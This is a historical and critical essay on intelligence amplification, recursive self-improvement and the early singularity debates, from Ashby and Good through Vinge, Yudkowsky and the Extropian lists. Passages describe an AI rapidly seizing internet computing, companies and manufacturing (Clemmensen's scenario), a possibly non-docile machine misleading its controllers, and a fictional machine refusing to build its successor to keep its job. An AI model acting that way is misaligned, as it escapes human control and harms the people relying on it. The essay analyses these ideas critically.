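# Intelligence amplification and the early idea of the singularity

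## What intelligence amplification and the singularity mean

Intelligence amplification means raising a mind's ability from outside, through a tool, training, a change to the brain, or help from a smarter system. Taken broadly, it includes writing and multiplication tables. From the 1950s onward, a few scientists and science-fiction writers added the idea that a mind able to improve minds might also improve itself, and that the improved mind could then make further improvements more effectively. "The singularity" became the usual name for the point at which something smarter than a human takes over that work, though people have also used the word for several other things.

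The subject involves two questions. The first is whether a capable system can make a less capable one smarter, rather than just think for it. The second is whether each improvement helps produce the next. The questions are easy to confuse, but a yes to one does not settle the other.

### A calculator, an operation, a teacher

A pupil who keeps getting four-digit multiplications wrong can get them right with a calculator. Once she gives it back, she gets them wrong again. The calculator improved her *aided performance* (how well she does with the tool) but not her *unaided ability* (how well she does once the tool is gone).

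Suppose instead that a drug or an operation gives her a larger working memory, so that she can hold the partial products in her head. Nobody can take this away from her before an exam, as they could a device. It might also help her with chess, grammar, or tasks that nobody had in mind at the time. The most radical form of this approach is uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer by scanning the brain. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, breaks it into three steps: scan a particular brain in enough detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, and run the reconstructed network on a powerful computer.

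A teacher who already knows long multiplication could instead show her the method. She keeps this gain too, but it covers little beyond multiplication. The defining feature of this case is that the help comes from a smarter mind. Teaching is a mild form of that help. A smarter mind might also rebuild the weaker one by redesigning the brain or, if the weaker mind is a program, by rewriting its code.

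The cases overlap. A machine that operates on the pupil's brain is a smarter mind making a lasting change. A calculator wired into her head is a tool she never puts down, so her "unaided" ability depends on whether the implant counts as part of her. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularised the singularity, listed two routes to amplification in a talk for a conference called Accelerating Change (Vinge, 2005). They were the biosciences and the interface between people and computers, which roughly match the operation and the calculator. The hero of his early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence by humans, who are the smarter minds in this case.

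### Two loops

In most amplification, A improves B but A stays the same. For example, a teacher might teach long multiplication to a new class each year. Each class gains about as much as the last, because the teacher hasn't become better at teaching.

In the other loop, A improves A. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a simple version in a talk, *5-Minute Singularity Intro* (2007). Suppose engineers invent brain-computer interfaces that make people substantially smarter. Those people will probably design the next generation of interfaces, and their successors will do an even better job on the one after that. Yudkowsky considers an AI that rewrites its own source code the purest case.

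*Recursive self-improvement* is the general term for improvement in which the thing improved also makes the next improvement. A *seed AI* is a program built to do this, starting below human level and able to understand and rewrite itself. The term also covers a series of machines in which each designs a better successor. Strictly speaking, no machine in the series improves itself, but each new machine takes over the designing. The statistician I. J. Good called such a series an *intelligence explosion* in 1965. Its expected end point is *superintelligence*, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

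The difference between the loops shows in a calculation from a letter that Yudkowsky published in the magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000 and reposted by email in July 2001. If computing speed doubles every two years, with human researchers working at an unchanging pace, four doublings take eight years. If AIs running on those same computers do the research instead, they think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so any number of doublings would fit inside four years.

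Yudkowsky wrote that people speculated about this "half-seriously", which seems about right. The sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the one before. If each took twice as much, the faster researchers would only just keep up, and doublings would go on arriving every two years. (It also assumes that no step, such as building a chip factory, still runs at human speed.)

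Closing the loop is therefore not enough for runaway improvement, which also depends on the *returns to improvement*, meaning how much further gain a given gain makes possible. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, states the condition by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction: each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Call that average *k*. When *k* is below 1, a single improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in all, counting itself, and then the process dies out. The total is two if *k* is 0.5 and ten if *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or above, the series has no limit, and only something outside it, such as physical limits, can stop it.

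In the five-minute talk, Yudkowsky says that if you can improve intelligence "even a little", the process accelerates, like a pen that starts to tip when balanced on its end. This seems too quick, because the process accelerates only if returns are high enough. When *k* is 0.5, there is still a feedback loop, but it dies out.

### Three senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" came from mathematics, where a function can go to infinity, and from physics, where known laws break down at the centre of a black hole. Yudkowsky's letter credits Vinge with first applying it to the future, but Bostrom quotes an earlier use, from a 1958 tribute in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge added the link to minds greater than ours.

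By 2007 the word "singularity" had spread so widely that Yudkowsky sorted its uses into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

*Accelerating change* is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

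The *event horizon* is Vinge's idea that the future becomes different in kind once technology can improve on human brains, which have produced all technology so far. The strong form of this claim is that nobody can predict anything beyond that point, because you would have to be as smart as a smarter mind to know what it will do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. To know where it will move, you must play at its level. The example also shows a weakness in the strong claim, since a mediocre player who cannot guess Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win.

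Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the *intelligence explosion* school. Its core claim is the A-improves-A loop, and its strong claim is that *k* exceeds 1, so the loop produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky complained that people mixed these ideas together. The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, some people extend Moore's law (the steady doubling of computing power) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast the year 2099. This contradicts both the strong horizon claim, that no such forecast is possible, and the strong explosion claim, that progress would have departed from Moore's law long before then. An old Extropian list of frequently asked questions instead defined the singularity as the time when technology develops at its fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky objected that this definition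 came with no argument.

From here on, *singularity* means the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress. This is close to the core of Vinge's sense and to the glossary entry in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length design document for AI that stays benevolent. The definition does not specify whether anyone can predict what comes after that point, or how fast change happens then. The AISafety.info explainer *What are the differences between a singularity* notes that people have used the word inconsistently and that it has largely dropped out of the vocabulary of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI pursue the goals people intend.

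### Hard and soft takeoff

A *takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *AI Takeoff*, a *hard* takeoff lasts minutes to months and a *soft* one lasts years to decades. Older texts draw the line elsewhere. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defines a hard takeoff as one that takes days or hours, while a table in the same document gives "weeks or hours" for a hard takeoff and "months or years" for a slow one. Vinge put a hard takeoff at perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning signs. A three-month takeoff is therefore hard by the wiki entry's definition but slow by the 2001 table's, so people who seem to disagree about speed may just be using different definitions.

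Some talk of hard takeoff was also meant as a safety margin. In 2001, Yudkowsky compared designing safe AI to planning a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. He argued that a designer of safe AI should reason like the engineer and plan for a fast takeoff. He also said that a fast takeoff was the most likely case, so it can be hard to tell in those writings whether he is making a forecast or allowing a safety margin.

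How fast a takeoff happens is a separate question from what causes it. AISafety.info points out that a hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, because ordinary work by human researchers might produce a big enough jump. Self-improvement could also be slow, at least at first. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called an intelligence explosion very likely while predicting a slow takeoff.

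### The people and the lists

Most of the early argument took place among transhumanists, who hold that people can and should use technology to become more than human. Yudkowsky later defended this outlook with an example. Lead exposure threatens to lower a boy's IQ from 120 to 110, and nearly everyone agrees that it would be good to protect him. His sister has an IQ of 110, and Yudkowsky argued that if a safe treatment could raise it to 120, that would be good too.

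In 1988 Max More, a British philosophy student in California, and a friend who wrote as Tom Morrow started a magazine called *Extropy*, a word they meant as the opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew several of the people involved, puts the first print run at 50 copies. The Extropians email list followed in 1991, and the Extropy Institute, which ran conferences, in 1992. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable archive, puts the list's traffic at about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years.

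The Extropian subscribers were not a representative group. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, reports polls from February and March 2002 in which more than 80% were male, more than half were under 30, and 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. On average, they expected the next breakthrough or shake-up that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017. About a fifth expected no such event, only equal acceleration everywhere.

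Yudkowsky thought the list had too much show and too little work. An April 1999 announcement repeated three complaints about it: hardly anyone discussed what to do now, the participants had no resources, and too many posts were poor. It launched a smaller list for "Singularitarians", with Yudkowsky approving each member. According to Goertzel, discussions there led to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that set out to build a seed AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

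Around 2001 Yudkowsky set up another list, SL4, short for "shock level 4". *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, explains that people who wanted to discuss the most shocking technology needed a separate list because most people cannot reason coherently about technology too many shock levels above what they already know. The split was friendly enough that SL4 held its first live chat, in February 2002, on the Extropy Institute's server. In his invitation, Yudkowsky warned newcomers that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, and that he preferred not to go over the basics again.

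Besides Yudkowsky, the memoir names the programmer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson (who co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler), More and Goertzel. Its author is no longer sure who was on which list.

Nearly all of this is informal email that was neither refereed nor redrafted. Bostrom, who took part in these circles, wrote that the quality of postings had been "varied (putting it mildly)", but that the best were well ahead of anything in print. A post is evidence of what one person argued on one day, and people changed their views quickly. For example, the 1999 charter for the Singularitarian list called for reaching the singularity as fast as possible and ruled most discussion of ethics off-topic. Two years later its author published *Creating Friendly AI*, about how to design AI with benevolent goals.

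Yudkowsky has since disowned the work of this period, calling everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" on a personal website. That is a good reason not to quote a 2001 post as Yudkowsky's present view, but it gives little indication of which arguments were wrong. On the same page, Yudkowsky is less harsh about a 2002 book chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, judging it no longer useful for building an AI but still a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

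## 1956 to 1965: Ashby's amplifier, Engelbart's tools and Good's intelligence explosion

The people on those email lists took both of their main ideas from papers about forty years old. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), argued that people could build a machine to solve problems beyond their own intellect. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed a team that would use its own tools to build better ones. In 1965 Good argued that machines would take over building better machines entirely.

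### Selection as the measure of intelligence

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, began by observing that IQ tests had found nobody above 200. Looking for cleverer people would therefore gain little, just as the Romans would have gained little by breeding stronger slaves. The steam engine multiplied physical strength. A workman in 1956 could call on a thousand horsepower, though his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one, and Ashby reckoned that an amplifier with the same ratio would give a thinker an IQ of a million. That number means very little, because an IQ score gives someone's place in a population and can't be meaningfully multiplied, and Ashby soon moved to a better measure.

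Ashby proposed that intelligence consists of selecting the right option from many, and that producing the options is easy. A child doodling at random might write cos²x + sin²x = 1. If the left and right turns of colliding air molecules are coded as binary digits, the same equation appears over a hundred thousand times a second in every cubic centimetre of air. The child is not a mathematician, because he would just as readily write that the sum is 2. As he learns mathematics, he produces fewer equations, and a larger share of them are right.

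The size of a selection depends on the number of options. Choosing one of two is a 1-bit selection, and choosing one of 1,024 is a 10-bit selection, because it takes ten halvings to get from 1,024 down to 1. In Ashby's example, a man who knows of two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to ring Green, which is a 1-bit selection. His decision leads his secretary to select Green too, by finding Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection.

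Ashby argued that a designer can use a small amount of selection to choose a device that will do the main selecting. He was answering a standard objection, that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select and so can do no more than the designer can. A medieval engineer might have said the same about power, since no lever gives out more work than a man puts in. But a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory turning. He does a little work to lift the coal, and the burning coal does far more. Energy is conserved at both stages, and power is amplified because the second stage can be much bigger than the first.

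### How to get an answer you could not have devised

Suppose a gardener wants seedlings that reach 30 centimetres in a month. She has ten additives, each of which she can put in the feed or leave out, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible feeds. Only one of them works. She doesn't know enough chemistry to identify it, but she can measure seedlings. So she builds a device that mixes a feed at random, gives it to a tray of seedlings and measures them after a month. If they are too short, it mixes another feed, and it stops when they reach 30 centimetres.

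If she chose height from four possible goals, she did 2 bits of selecting and the device did 10. The extra selection came from the seedlings, whose growth carries information she never had about feeds. In a 1952 paper on whether a mechanical chess-player can outplay its designer, Ashby had similarly argued that a machine that uses information from its own experience can end up with more design in it than the designer supplied.

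Ashby's general version couples a system X, which holds the problem, to a system S, which carries the test. Each affects the other, so the pair can settle only in a state where both are at rest. Ashby describes this as each having a veto over the other. The designer builds S to rest only when the desired condition holds in X, and connects it to a source of random variation such as a noisy vacuum tube. S keeps disturbing X until the condition holds, then shuts out the noise, and both systems stay as they are. Ashby had already built a machine on this plan, the homeostat, whose goal was to keep four needles steady at the centre of their range. A bystander could set its internal connections in any way, and the machine would try combinations from a stock of about 300,000, taken from a table of random numbers, until the needles came to rest at the centre.

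Krippendorff's entry *Intelligence Amplification*, in an online dictionary of cybernetics, reduces Ashby's amplifier to a generator, a selector and a loop between them that stops when the outcome meets a criterion set from outside. The designer contributes intelligence by setting that criterion and building the machine. Many AI systems of the past decade also generate candidates and keep the ones that pass a test.

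Ashby proved that if the system ever settles, it settles in a state that passes the test. The theorem doesn't establish whether or when the system will settle.

### The size of the search and the quality of the test

The gardener's device needs 1,024 trays on average, which at one tray a month is about 85 years. With twenty additives it would need about a million trays. Ashby knew that this was the obvious objection and gave the whole second half of the paper to it. (His own illustration goes wrong. He has ten men a side on a chessboard with about six moves each, and concludes that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for each player. But he multiplied as if all ten men moved at once. Only one moves per turn, which gives 60 choices, and 60⁴ is about 13 million, or thirteen seconds' work.)

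He had several reasons to think that real searches would be shorter. One is that you can search in a model instead of the world. Leverrier and Adams found Neptune with pencil and paper in months, when sweeping the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. If the gardener had a dwarf plant that responded to feed in the same way but grew in a day, her 85 years would shrink to under three. Another reason is that experience rules out whole regions of the search. In many natural systems a small change in the cause makes only a small change in the effect, so a few samples show which direction to search.

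The search shrinks most when the parts of an answer can be tested separately. If each additive helps or hinders growth regardless of the others, the gardener can test each one with and without, which takes 20 trays instead of 1,024. Ashby's example has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each. At one test a second, trying every combination would take so many years that the number has nearly 2,000 digits, while testing the components one by one would take a little over a day. The minimum for the gardener is ten tests, one for each bit in the choice, if every test could halve the remaining options.

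The outcome therefore depends on where a given problem falls between the floor and the ceiling. Ashby thought that social and economic systems often break into nearly separate parts, but he admitted that nobody had properly explored the question and claimed only that the possibility was "still open".

Ashby gave much less attention to the test. His example of a hard problem is to find an organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A permanent curfew and forced labour might satisfy all three conditions, and S would accept them because it tests only those three figures. The gardener who selects seedlings for height has the same problem if the tall ones are poisonous. Models make this problem worse as well as better, since a search inside a model finds whatever passes the test in the model. Somebody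 still has to know that the model is right, which is most of the difficulty for a national economy.

Ashby's amplifier improves a person's aided performance but not their unaided ability, so the gardener gets her feed without getting better at chemistry. The scheme also lacks a second loop, because the device does not get better at searching. Still, Ashby did give a reason to think that people can build something better than themselves at finding answers, and Good's argument depends on this being possible.

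### Engelbart's bootstrapping

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a closer partnership between people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. Such work had filled about 85 per cent of Licklider's own "thinking" time when he kept a record of it in 1957. He expected the partnership to last perhaps ten years, or perhaps 500, until machines outdid the brain at most of what it does.

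In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) started from the claim that intelligence was probably not what held people back at the time. His unit of study was the H-LAM/T system, a human using language, artifacts (physical tools) and methodology (ways of working) in which he is trained. People joked during the study that he was after an "intelligence amplifier", Ashby's term. He rejected the term at first because he did not plan to make anyone more intelligent, but later accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system and not to the person inside it.

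Engelbart thought of the system as a hierarchy in which small skills combine into larger ones, so a change to one part can affect others. He imagined a typewriter with a pencil-like reader that copies any printed line you run it over. At first it only saves retyping. But once drafting takes less effort, a writer can put thoughts down in any order and rearrange them later. The writer can also keep more elaborate notes, which makes more elaborate methods practical. To test the reverse effect, his team tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. Writing became slower, larger and less accurate, and Engelbart argued that a civilisation with only brick-pencils would have kept different records and thought different thoughts. The experiment measured only handwriting, so his claim about civilisation is an inference, though a plausible one.

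Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers because they already work with computers and their programs are easy to test. They also write programs for research on augmentation, so any improvement in their tools speeds up the research itself. He called this the "basic regenerative feature". A group of four to six people would build tools for the kind of programming they were doing, use those tools to build the next ones, and so on. Later the work would divide, with one group improving the researchers' own tools, "lifting itself by the bootstraps" in his phrase, and another turning the results into systems for everyone else.

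This is a real loop that includes people, and its speed depends on how much of their work the tools can speed up. Suppose programming takes up 40 per cent of the group's time. Tools that double programming speed would cut a year's work to 0.8 of a year, and tools that made programming instantaneous would cut it only to 0.6. The rest of the time goes to reading, arguing, training people and finding out what they can use. Engelbart partly dealt with this by having some of the group study everything the researchers did and pick the next thing to improve, but people still read and learn at a human pace. Engelbart wrote that the research could "probably spiral upwards indefinitely", but did not claim that it would keep accelerating.

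Engelbart had little evidence yet. The most striking figures in his report, such as three augmented people working perhaps ten times as effectively as three ordinary ones, come from a fictional demonstration he wrote to convey what the work might be like. He had once recommended controlled experiments from the start, but now thought that real gains would be obvious without careful measurement, and that if nothing was obvious after a year or so it would be time to "begin incorporating more science". This approach lets a group start sooner, but the group then judges its own tools by how they feel to use.

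### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good published versions of his argument at least three times. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture given at IBM, said that once a good enough machine existed, people could put it to work designing a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". In Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the designers begin with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, go on to a human baby and then to a baby Newton, educate the result, teach it how it works and ask it for a larger and more economical model. The famous version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where "ultraintelligent" means roughly what this subject now calls superintelligent. With its steps separated, the argument goes like this:

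1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.
4. The same goes for each successor, and designing the next machine does not get harder faster than the designers get better.
5. People will build a first ultraintelligent machine.

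Good concluded that there would be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good states all of this except premise 4.

Step 3 doesn't quite follow from the first two steps, which show that the machine is a better designer than any person but not that it can improve on itself. The argument presumably assumes that because people designed the first machine, a better designer could improve on their work. This seems mostly right, but the definition compares the machine with any one person, while the first such machine will probably be the work of thousands of people over decades. Many copies of the machine might make up the difference, though running them would cost more.

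The argument depends more on premise 4, which is the same assumption about returns to improvement that Yudkowsky needed for his sum of ever-quicker doublings. Suppose that each machine thinks twice as fast as the last, and that the first takes a year to design its successor. If each design needs one and a half times as much thinking as the one before, ten generations take less than four years. If each needs twice as much, they take ten years, and if each needs three times as much, they take 113 years, including 38 for the tenth alone. The other premises are true in all three cases. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good said that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever happened before in any science. The ten-year case might well meet that standard. In the last case machines still surpass people, but each step takes longer than the one before.

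Good does not really defend premise 4, and in 1965 he wrote "unquestionably" instead of giving an argument. He comes closest to a defence in his reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people could make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, then "at double the cost" it could fairly probably be ultraintelligent. In the 1962 essay he similarly claimed that the step from a baby to a baby Newton would need only a small percentage increase in cost. Both remarks are about the gap between ordinary and outstanding minds. If they are right, the first ultraintelligent machine would come soon after the first human-level one, which supports premise 5, but they give no reason to think that the tenth redesign would be as easy as the first.

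Good had considered in 1962 whether machine intelligence has a ceiling somewhere below gifted human standards. He thought it "odds on" that it does not, and suggested that if it did, specially bred human geniuses might find a way through. He also wondered whether a brain above a certain size would run into insuperable problems of organisation, as very large businesses can. He preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer, for example that a bigger head would make us top-heavy. Those explanations remove one piece of evidence for such a limit, but they do not show that large artificial brains would escape it. One of the volume's editors objected in brackets that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress. The editor's example, psychical research, is now dated, but designing a better mind could also be a problem of that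 kind. Critics attacked this gap in the argument in the 1990s, and Yudkowsky later opened a long paper with Good's paragraph and recast it as a question about growth rates.

An odder objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could improve itself bit by bit, adding new equipment until it was unrecognisable. His reply replaces the series of machines with a single machine that rewrites itself. In the 1959 lecture he expressed a similar idea more exactly, defining learning as improving a procedure in the light of experience and "learning of type II" as improving the procedure that does the improving. He used the idea to speculate about the layers of the cortex, but did not connect it with the explosion he described eight pages later.

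### The docile machine, and when it would arrive

Good's condition is that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. But people would have to trust the machine before they could rely on its advice, since a machine that was not docile could give advice too. The condition also covers only the first machine. If that machine designs a second, its own docility helps only if it is both disposed and able to make its successor docile. In 1959 Good had written more directly that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

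Good still wanted ultraintelligent machines built, and his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", though he added that "the sign is uncertain".

Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, and Vinge quoted that forecast in *Technological Singularity* (1993), along with Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Good was much more accurate about the design. He expected a vast artificial neural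 network that learned partly through positive and negative reinforcement.

Good also saw a role for the kind of work Licklider and Engelbart were doing. Until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, he expected the best intellectual feats to come from people and computers working very closely together, and he thought that such successes by about 1980 would attract the money for the rest of the work. The machine would need to handle ordinary language well so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor quickly.

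## 1993 to 2000: Vinge's singularity and the dispute over whether improvement speeds itself up

When Vinge restated Good's argument at a NASA symposium in March 1993, the date by which Good expected an ultraintelligent machine was less than eight years away. Vinge accepted Good's idea of runaway improvement but thought that people with better tools or better brains could start it as well as machines. Over the next seven years, members of the Extropians mailing list argued about Good's unstated premise that designers' ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of designing the next mind.

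### Four routes and two dates

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge listed four ways to get a mind smarter than any human. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might "wake up" together with its users. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and from that trend Vinge forecast a smarter-than-human mind within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates that people could check. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

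The dates depended on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain in raw power in ten to forty years. One minority put the largest machines of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than generally believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles every two years, closing the smaller gap takes 20 years and closing the larger one takes 66, so computers would match the brain in either 2012 or 2058. Vinge thought that the singularity might never come if the larger gap was real. In that case, hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further progress.

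Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that there would be a runaway. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection can test changes on living animals. People can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would bring another change of the same size, and some of the faster progress would go into making smarter minds, even more quickly. The analogy supports the idea that a new way to run simulations can speed up progress enormously. It gives less support to the idea that one speedup leads to the next, since people have had foresight for tens of thousands of years without using it to build a better brain.

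Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone could amount to the strong kind, and asked whether a thousand years of thought by a sped-up dog's mind would ever add up to one human insight. Most of the arithmetic in the later arguments applies only to the weak kind.

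### The case for amplifying people

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so improving that mind from within should be easier than working out what it is and then building a machine to match it. He also thought that amplification was already under way, though most of the people developing it didn't recognise it as such. In his example, a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation, even without a network connection, could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. The example concerns what people can do with the help of tools, as do most of the projects he proposed.

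Vinge wanted people and computers to enter chess tournaments as teams, which might do for amplification what admitting chess programs had done for AI. He wanted displays that would let a person's intuition guide a computer through searches that researchers normally left to the machine. He complained that decision-support software behaved too much like an oracle, and said the user should be able to guide the program as well. For groups, he proposed something like a new *Rules of Order*, with software to keep members' egos from getting in the way of their expertise.

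Vinge's more radical proposals involved wiring computers into the nervous system. A link of only 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to work through menus. Tapping the optic nerve might give a million bits a second, but would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and a huge number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast new channel to an adult brain looked much harder, so Vinge suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the connection.

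Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but admitted that he could not show it. He wrote that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

The claim that people are an easier starting point may well be right for the first superhuman mind, but runaway improvement also requires that mind to be good at making the next one. When a person works with a computer, only the computer improves every year, and Engelbart's bootstrapping ran into the same limit. In *Singularity*, a message to the Extropians list, Vinge (1998) granted that amplification might develop slowly but thought it might be explosive once it arrived.

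### Clemmensen's timetable

In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) had a much faster timetable for the partnership of person and computer. He expected the pair to cross the threshold before any AI did, because it needed no breakthrough in understanding how people think. The person would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer would store, retrieve, calculate and draw pictures. Clemmensen did not think the pair needed brain implants, since the idea that a better connection would release untapped potential in the brain was unproven. The eye already takes in a great deal, so the computer could present a problem as a moving scene, as a flight simulator or the game *Doom* does. The person could steer with a joystick and a microphone, but the software for this was still missing.

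The threshold in this account is a system "modestly more intelligent than the most intelligent human", where intelligence means technical creativity. Such a system rewrites its own software until it makes the best possible use of every computer it can reach, probably the whole internet. Clemmensen allowed "a few hours at most" for this. Next, the system buys control of suitable companies and orders machine tools, which it uses to make more machine tools. A mind of human ability would need a few days to three weeks for that stage, but this system might need only hours. It then builds assemblers, machines that make things atom by atom, including more assemblers.

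The person's role during those few hours is unclear. Someone who makes a decision every five seconds makes 720 in an hour. If that is enough to direct the rewriting of the world's software, the computer must be doing nearly all of the technical creation itself, which makes it the AI that Clemmensen's approach was supposed to do without. But if the person's judgement matters, the rewriting has to wait for it, and a few hours looks far too short.

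Clemmensen also wrote that within an hour of coming into existence, the new system could discover whatever humanity could discover in the next five years. Five years is about 44,000 hours, so for this to be true, a system that starts out modestly smarter than a person would very soon have to work 44,000 times as fast as all of science. He concluded that if such a system was achievable soon, nearly all other research was make-work. He also saw no point in delay, because nobody could prevent a bad outcome and a good one would save people who would otherwise die waiting.

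He described a feedback loop in which better tools make better tools, with the printing press and the computer each raising the rate of progress. But he didn't explain why a modest lead over the best human would be enough to set off a series of such advances.

### Infinity in four years

Yudkowsky put numbers on the feedback in an email that Hanson answered on 17 November 1996. Yudkowsky started from the rule that computer power doubles every two years, then restated it as doubling every two *subjective* years, meaning two years of thinking by whoever does the research. Under the restated rule, computer power "goes to infinity" four years after computers become as good at the research as people. The next day, in *Sites*, an announcement to the same list, Yudkowsky (1996) introduced *Staring Into the Singularity*, the essay that made the example well known.

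This is the original version of the calculation in his later letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, in which successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of no more than four years. That limit holds if the task stays equally hard. If each doubling took one and a half times as much thinking as the last, there would still be an explosion, but the total would be eight years.

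Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two subjective years.

The first objection is weaker than the second. William Kitchen pointed out in his own answer to Yudkowsky that the example begins with computers already as intelligent as people, and from there speed alone would be enough. But Kitchen had a good reason to doubt the two subjective years. Chip designers were already using computers to lay out circuits, simulate them and check them for errors, and each generation of chips made those tools better. The number of designers had also grown a lot. So the thinking that went into each doubling had been rising for decades, while the time between doublings had stayed about the same.

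If that is right, each doubling was harder than the one before. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to produce much the same curve, with a doubling time that was perhaps shorter but still constant. Eugene Leitl, another regular on the list, rejected the starting point too. He told Yudkowsky that hardware improved in jumps and that memory was hardly getting faster.

Yudkowsky soon stopped defending the series. In September 1998 he said it illustrated positive feedback but did not describe a plausible situation, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still thought it was pessimistic, since it left out any improvement in the quality of thought.

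### One jump or many

Two months before the four-year sum, Hanson (1996) had raised a more basic doubt in *What is Intelligence?*, which asked the other list members where they thought intelligence resides. Giving a brain more speed or better concepts leaves it the same intelligence, only faster or more knowledgeable. The others seemed to believe in some further central quality that was fixed for now but would rise sharply once minds could alter their own hardware. Hanson suggested that there may not be much more to being smart than what we know and how fast we think. In that case, minds that can alter themselves would get one big jump in speed, then diminishing returns as they ran out of easy speedups.

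In *Staring Into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky defined smartness by what you find obvious, what you can find obvious in hindsight, what you can invent and what you can comprehend. This definition identifies a quality besides speed and memory, but it leaves open whether more of that quality is easy to get, and Hanson had already said that it might not be.

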